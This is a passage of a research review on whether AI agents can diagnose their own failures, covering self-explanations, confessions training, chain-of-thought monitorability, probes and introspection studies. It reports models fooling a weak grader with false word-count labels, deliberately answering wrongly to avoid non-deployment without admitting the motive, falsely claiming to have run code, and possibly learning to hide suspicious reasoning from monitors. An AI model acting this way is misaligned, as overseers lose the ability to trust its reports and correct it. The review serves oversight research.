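Training worked better when the models only had to answer yes or no. Both models learned to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour about as well as Opus did. But in a separate test with two small models, each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as its own, which suggests that they were learning general patterns rather than relying on their own internal states.

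Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may be less positive than those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A patient description contains a short list of features, and a model can easily name the ones that affect its answer. CHIVE selects mistakes and odd choices in open-ended responses, where the cause may be a parameter name that the model does not mention. A failed plan is usually more like the CHIVE cases.

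Finding a candidate cause may still be fairly easy. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had used a tool that reads a model's activations to explain its strange behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In each case, at least 60 per cent of attempts included the published cause among the first three guesses. Determining which guess is right is harder, so an agent's explanation of its failure is most useful as a hypothesis to test, for example by replaying the run.

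### Reports that follow the wording

An agent's reports about itself can also change when nothing relevant has changed. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had agents built on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. With every action, the agent had to rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

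The agents could also use a tool that supposedly reset their "internal processing state" but only returned a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the agents rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, although none of the 200 runs in the study succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. The reassuring description alone produced the full drop, and in two of the four models the drop remained even when Szeider told them to ignore such language and consider only their progress.

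These ratings don't measure progress on the task. Szeider notes that they could still be faithful reports of some internal state that the wording changed. The agents also rated how they were doing rather than explaining why they had failed. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about agents' progress reports. A sales agent that used a tool called "verify file" might become more confident in its data even if the tool checked nothing.

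### Why fluent self-criticism is weak evidence

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) compared how well models judge with how they explain their mistakes. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 each wrote a short answer about happiness. The 17-year-old's was the most formal. Six models had to match the answers to the students' ages and genders and rate their own confidence. Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the models to explain their choices.

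DeepSeek V4 used the word "stereotype" or a related form in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. But it had the lowest accuracy in the basic version of the task, at 23 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and the highest average confidence, at 88 per cent. Claude Fable 5 used such words in 18 of 96 explanations, and was right 94 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 67 per cent.

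Lee concludes that a model's skill at explaining its mistakes doesn't reflect the quality of its judgement. DeepSeek's explanations may still be faithful, because a model that stereotypes people can correctly name stereotyping as the cause of its mistakes. DeepSeek also had more mistakes to explain than Claude did. But it gave its explanations after learning the answers, when stereotyping was an easy guess, and Lee had no independent way to check whether stereotyping was the cause. The study also used only three texts, and Lee counted words without checking whether each explanation applied them to the model's own reasoning.

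These findings are compatible with Mayne and colleagues' positive result. An explanation can improve predictions on average by describing a model's general habits, even if something else caused its behavior in a particular case. Suppose the sales agent explains that it assumes euros unless a file clearly states another currency. This could help a user predict many of its reports. But if this month's report failed because the file was out of date, the agent has identified the wrong belief. Repairing that report requires a correct explanation of that particular failure.

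### Admitting an error without naming its cause

Training can make models more likely to report what they did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes a separate *confession* after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty and completeness. Admitting a violation doesn't lower the reward for the main answer, so the model gains little by hiding it.

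OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher.

In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences even when the count was wrong, which fooled the weak model grading its work. In its confession, it admitted missing the required lengths. As training continued, the weak grader became worse at spotting such violations in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate. Barak and colleagues argue that the confessions improved because admitting a specific violation is easier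 than inventing a convincing defence, and a grader can easily check the admission.

This method is less suited to finding false beliefs. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions occurred when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it didn't realise that it had made a mistake. An agent that mistakenly believes the amounts are in euros is in the same position, so it has nothing to confess until someone shows it that the total is wrong.

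Even an honest admission may leave out the cause. In a follow-up test, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. In most of the confessions that Barak and colleagues counted as failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay below the threshold. Similarly, the sales agent could truthfully report that its total doesn't match the ledger without identifying the belief that caused the mismatch.

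*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compares several ways of detecting misbehaviour such as lying, flattering the user or cheating on a coding task. Asking the model itself gave an average AUROC of 0.776, and having a stronger outside model read the transcript gave 0.828. In one case, the model falsely claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when questioned.

The researchers then trained the same model, in a separate role called the *observer*, to answer questions about its behaviour. They rewarded the observer only for accuracy, and it scored 0.907. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the original model's internal computations helped. But Karvonen and colleagues found that models could learn to predict each other equally well, so the advantage may depend on the task. Most of these tests check whether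 a certain behaviour occurred, which is easier than identifying the belief behind a failure.

### Is reasoning written during the run a better record?

When an agent writes its reasoning before it acts, it doesn't yet know that it will fail, so it can't adapt the account to the failure as it could in a later explanation. If the sales agent wrote "no currency given, so I'll assume euros" before adding up the amounts, that is better evidence of its assumption than the same sentence written after a complaint.

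Such reasoning is usually called *chain of thought*. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes using it to learn which steps a model took from using it to learn why the model gave a certain answer. A written calculation may show the steps well, but to learn why the model gave its answer, a reader has to know whether the stated reason actually led to it.

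Karvonen and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful explanation. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. After the researchers moved the show to the bottom of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show was just as famous, so its place in the list must have mattered more than the reason the model gave.

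Sometimes the reasoning omits the decisive belief. In another case, a user asked for an alternative history in which US president Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model described the peace-seeking historical Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning planned the events without mentioning how it would portray him. When the researchers replaced Wilson with an invented name, only 3 of 30 responses described a peace-seeking leader. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the user's request, and its reasoning usually gave no sign of this.

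These are selected examples from a small model and don't show how often reasoning misleads. There is also evidence that reasoning helps. Mayne and colleagues reached the same positive conclusion when they gave the predictors the models' reasoning instead of their explanations. Barak and colleagues compared reasoning with confessions on tests that included whether a hint had influenced an answer. A monitor that read the reasoning often did better than one that read the confession, although confessions sometimes improved the results. They point out that a confession answers a fixed set of questions, while reasoning may reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about.

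Models' written reasoning may become less informative in the future. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes. For example, models may learn to hide suspicious reasoning if developers penalise it during training, or they may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The paper studies how rewarding the wrong behaviour can also make written reasoning harder to monitor.

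Users may not be able to read the original reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models gave users only summaries as of May 2026, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary is of little use for diagnosis if it leaves out, for example, a brief assumption about currency that the agent never mentioned again.

### How little of the evidence comes from failed runs

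Mayne and colleagues, Eftekharizadeh and Lee all tested explanations of short, self-contained judgements. About 91 per cent of the prompts in CHIVE's main collection came from ordinary chats, and the rest included tools or special instructions. A second collection used simulated scenarios with several turns, but each investigation explained only one response. OpenAI's confessions likewise cover only the model's last answer. The tests of the observer included just 40 examples of coding agents, and the question was whether a proposed action was cheating.

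Szeider's agents failed at a task with many steps, but they reported their strain, not what caused the failure. *BenchTrace*, described earlier, is the closest evidence from complete runs, but its models diagnosed other agents' runs as well and weren't explaining decisions they had just made. It also compared their answers with annotations instead of testing whether correcting the stated cause would have prevented the failure.

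To test an agent's explanation directly, researchers could ask the agent which belief caused its failure, correct only that belief and replay the run several times. They could then do the same with a belief chosen by another model that had read the same log. If correcting the agent's choice made the run succeed more often, its explanation would contain information that an outside reader couldn't work out from the log.

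## Do models know more about their errors than they say?

Language models' activations often contain information about their errors that their answers leave out. Classifiers trained on the activations of small models find the step that went wrong considerably more often than the models do when asked. But that doesn't mean the models know where the error is, because a classifier can learn patterns that the model never uses.

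### How a linear probe works

As a language model reads a log, each of its layers turns every *token* (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, often thousands long. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Zheng and colleagues used this formula to score each step of a failed run:

s(x) = w · x̂ + b, where x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the list of activations at the last token of the step. Subtracting the mean μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ puts them on the same scale. Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b and leaves the language model unchanged.

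Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per step, and the probe had learned the weights 2 and −1, with b = 0. If opening the sales file gave (0.5, 0.2), its score would be 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. If adding up the amounts gave (1.5, −0.5), its score would be 3.5. The probe picks the step with the highest score, which here is adding up the amounts.

To train the probe, the researchers labelled the marked step in each training run as 1 and every other step as 0. Each run has only one marked step, so they gave that step extra weight. In a run of nine steps, it would count eight times as much as each of the others.

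### What the probes found

Zheng and colleagues tested seven small open models on Who&When. The table compares the best of three ways of asking each model with a probe and with *grafting*, a method explained below. The figures are step accuracy in percentages:

| Model | Asked, short runs | Probe, short runs | Grafting, short runs | Asked, long runs | Probe, long runs | Grafting, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
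| Qwen 0.5B | 24 | 37 | 38 | 11 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 21 | 44 | 33 | 18 | 25 | 25 |
| Qwen 7B | 14 | 48 | 30 | 7 | 29 | 11 |
| Llama 1B | 21 | 37 | 35 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| Llama 3B | 22 | 46 | 35 | 7 | 29 | 25 |
| Gemma 1B | 14 | 43 | 24 | 4 | 18 | 21 |
| Gemma 4B | 11 | 44 | 22 | 7 | 21 | 18 |

In every case, the probes found the step more often than asking the model did. On short runs, the probe for Qwen 7B did about as well as the much larger commercial models when asked. Zheng and colleagues call the difference between probes and answers a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

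However, the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled failures and the models were not. Some of the gap may therefore be due to training on the benchmark. The test sets are also so small that one long run changes a score by almost four percentage points.

### Connecting the information to the answer

Grafting tries to get the information into the model's own answer. It uses *attention heads*, components that determine how much information the model takes from each earlier token. The method has three stages:

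1. **Find the locators.** Just before the model answers, each head gives some steps more attention than others. The step with the most attention counts as the head's vote. The researchers keep up to five heads whose votes often match the labels in the training runs.
2. **Find the writers.** They also keep up to five heads that contribute strongly to the step number the model gives, whether or not that number is right.
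3. **Connect them.** On a new run, the locators vote, and the researchers adjust the writers' activations to favour the number of the winning step.

Grafting needs labels to choose the locators, but not to diagnose a new run. It found more steps than the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and run length, although the gain for Qwen 7B on long runs was only one run. It usually found fewer steps than the probe. For some models, grafting was also worse than prompting at naming the responsible agent. Qwen 7B's agent accuracy on long runs was 32 per cent with grafting and 64 per cent with the best prompt. Grafting was also less accurate than prompting for Llama 3B on long runs and Gemma 4B on short ones.

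These results are better evidence of hidden knowledge than the probes' scores, because the locators are part of the model. But a head can attend to the right step without detecting anything wrong with it. If errors often begin in the plan, for example, a head that always attends to the plan would make a good locator.

### Why ReCast found little separation

*ReCast*, which appeared at about the same time, seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues. It compared the faulty steps in failed runs with the other steps, using activations from the last layer of Qwen3.5-27B. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In short runs, the faulty step had an average similarity of 0.90 to the step before it and 0.84 to all the other steps. In long runs, both averages were 0.77. Faulty steps from different runs didn't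 form a clear group either.

Both findings can be true because cosine similarity uses every number, while a probe can rely on just a few. Suppose two steps each produce a list of 1,000 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the lists differ in only one place. Their cosine similarity is 0.998, but a probe that uses only that place can tell them apart every time.

The studies also used different layers. Zheng and colleagues trained probes throughout the network, whereas *ReCast* measured similarity only in the last layer. When *ReCast* instead trained a small network on eight layers from different depths, that network found the faulty step in 45 per cent of short runs and 33 per cent of long ones. When asked, Qwen3.5-27B itself found it in at most 32 per cent of short runs and 17 per cent of long ones.

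The information is there, but extracting it took training on 2,540 runs, 1,496 of them labelled failures. The information may also have little to do with understanding the failure. With a 0.8-billion-parameter model in place of the 27-billion-parameter one, accuracy fell only to 38 per cent on short runs and 30 per cent on long ones. On one part of another benchmark, the smaller model did slightly better. Faulty steps also usually stood out more in *text embeddings*, lists of numbers that a separate small model computes from the wording of each step. Much of what the trained network uses may therefore be visible in the text.

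### Information that a model doesn't know

A probe can even find information in a network that has learned nothing. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences. They altered its activations while it read one of them, then asked which sentence they had altered. They repeated the test on versions of the model saved at different stages of its training:

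| Stage of training | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98% | 11% |
| Finished base model | 99% | 90% |

Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. Before training, the model's weights are random, so they hold no information about the sentences. The alteration leaves a trace that spreads to later tokens, and the probe learns to detect it. After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe could read the trace almost perfectly, but the model still couldn't report it.

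Low scores from questioning a model are also inconclusive. When Rubin and colleagues altered a later layer of the finished model, it answered correctly only 38 per cent of the time, so a model may be able to report some changes but not others.

A probe meant to find the faulty step in a failed run could learn what such steps usually look like instead of detecting what is wrong with a particular one. If most failures in its training data began when an agent opened a file, it might flag the step where the agent opened the file for the sales report, even though the file was up to date and the error was in the currency. Testing the probe on a different kind of agent and task would help reveal such shortcuts, as would comparing it with a classifier given only the text.

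That comparison has weakened one claim about models' access to their own beliefs. In the original experiment, models saw evidence that contradicted a fact they knew, such as a text saying that Rome is the capital of France. Researchers used the models' activations to measure which belief was stronger and sorted the results into three groups. After seeing some examples, the models could predict the group with moderate accuracy, which seemed to show that they had access to their own beliefs. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained a classifier on just the two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It did at least as well as the models, with 50 to 57 per cent accuracy compared with their 42 to 54 per cent. The models could therefore have made their predictions from the names, without access to their beliefs.

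### Correct information that doesn't guide the action

Diagnosis also requires knowing whether the agent used the information. Okcu and colleagues studied this in 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b, the model that sometimes walked into walls it had correctly reported. In each run, it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. It saw the whole grid at every step, so the researchers knew which moves were best.

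The researchers measured the model's beliefs in two ways. They showed it the same grid again and asked questions such as whether there was a wall to its left. They also trained classifiers, called probes, to read its position and the state of the key and door from its activations. On 15 grids, the model's reports about neighbouring walls were always right, while the position of a wall could be read less reliably from the activations.

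To compare beliefs with actions, Okcu and colleagues also estimated how much the model valued each situation, based on the moves it chose. They defined the *belief-action gap* as

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Both values are averages over the situations that, according to the probes, the model might be in. A gap of zero means the model chose the best move given its apparent beliefs and preferences. The average gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27 after the model reasoned about its move, although its position became harder to read from its activations. Its choices therefore improved without a more precise estimate of its position.

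In a related test, the researchers trained the same kind of value model to predict moves from activations. It predicted 96 per cent of the best moves but only 45 per cent of the moves the agent made. So the activations contained enough information to choose well, although the agent often didn't.

The model rarely corrected its beliefs when it changed its mind about a move. The researchers stopped it at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. In the decisions for which they also had reports of its beliefs, its preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 cases did any report change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The preference usually settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated its choice in writing, its preference had almost always settled already, typically more than 500 tokens earlier. An agent's written plan may therefore record a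 decision some time after the agent made it.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's choice. A sentence endorsing its second-ranked move changed the choice in 62 per cent of cases even when the model was at least 95 per cent sure, and more often when it was less sure. They then tried instead to push the model's activations towards a particular move, at a place where a classifier could read how decided the model was. The model chose that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as after a random edit.

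They caution that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure. The reports come from a separate run of the model and may include information it didn't use when it acted. The estimate of the model's preferences is also rough, since it predicted fewer than half of the moves.

### Can models notice their own internal states?

A model that could inspect its own activations might not need a probe. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using a method called *concept injection*. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a word such as "bread", subtracted its average activations for other words, and added the difference to its activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

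Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with the best layer and injection strength. To succeed, it had to report the thought before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the thought from seeing the word in its own output. None of the standard Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an agent explaining a mistake. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected "bread" into its activations before the answer, the model often said the word was intentional and gave a reason. It seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to say the word, but it made up the reason.

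Models also detect that something is unusual more easily than they identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. In the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 14 per cent in any layer. When it named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" three-quarters of the time, whatever concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects a disturbance without detecting its content, then guesses. An agent with the same ability might detect that something was wrong with its report and attribute the error to a stale file only because stale files are a common problem.

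Models may also be worse at detecting injections than they appear. With one injection setting, Qwen also said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, so injections can make a model agree with strange claims. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that this tendency to say yes explained the whole effect in small open models. Singh and colleagues used ordinary text to push four open models towards a concept without altering their activations. The models often reported an injection anyway, which suggests that they were reacting to anything unusual.

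An injected concept also differs from most false beliefs because it disturbs the model's normal processing. An agent that mistakes dollars for euros may be processing the file as it always does, in which case detecting disturbances wouldn't help it find the error.

### Can training make explanations more faithful?

Training can bring a model's explanations closer to its behaviour, at least when the question is narrow. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint in an exam question, were removed. They took the correct predictions from the model's behaviour before training. Since training can change behaviour, these examples might have taught the model to describe how it used to behave.

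The model's explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour unless Guo and colleagues also trained it to keep its behaviour close to the original. With that extra constraint, its behaviour still changed slightly and its explanations changed to match, an effect they call *introspective coupling*. On questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for exam hints, 82 per cent for judgements of personal disputes and 63 per cent for refusals.

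They also copied activations from one question to another and measured the effect on the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the constraint. This suggests that the answer and the explanation had come to rely on some of the same internal computation.

*Introspective coupling* tests only causes that the researchers already suspected. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) had models find the cause themselves, but in short texts. Doi and colleagues hid one word at a time in each text to find the word that most affected the model's classification, then trained two versions of Tulu-2 to name that word. An explanation counted as faithful if hiding the named word changed the classification.

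When classifying texts as positive or negative, the smaller version improved from 12 to 30 per cent. That is close to the limit for this test, because hiding even the most influential word changed the classification in only about 34 per cent of the training texts. Doi and colleagues also tested two other tasks and two other ways of explaining an answer. Training made the explanations more faithful in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and explanation type, and less faithful in the other three. These results may not carry over to agents, because both versions of Tulu-2 are small and a failed plan has many more possible causes than a sentence with one decisive word.

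### Larger models and their own runs

There is some evidence that larger models also encode information that they leave out of their output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't need labelled examples of what to look for.

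In one case, the method helped find a false belief behind a failure. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In a conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it answered. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. They then looked for a cause in the training data and found foreign-language messages that had been translated into English but paired with replies left in the original language.

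In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user who read only the answer would have assumed that the tool worked. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and registered the discrepancy as it replied. A separate analysis of its internal computation confirmed that it relied more on its own result than on the tool's.

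These descriptions often contain false details about the text the model has read, so they can't be taken literally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to themes that recur over several tokens, and they check important conclusions with other methods. The cases are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method would find the cause of a failure. In the broader test described earlier, Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations didn't help predict the causes of unusual behaviour.

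None of these studies measured how accurately activations reveal the false belief behind a large model's own failed runs. Zheng and colleagues' probes and *ReCast* used models that read other agents' logs, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. Okcu and colleagues studied a model's own decisions, but only on a small grid. Testing the strongest commercial models this way would require access to their activations, which developers don't normally give outside users.
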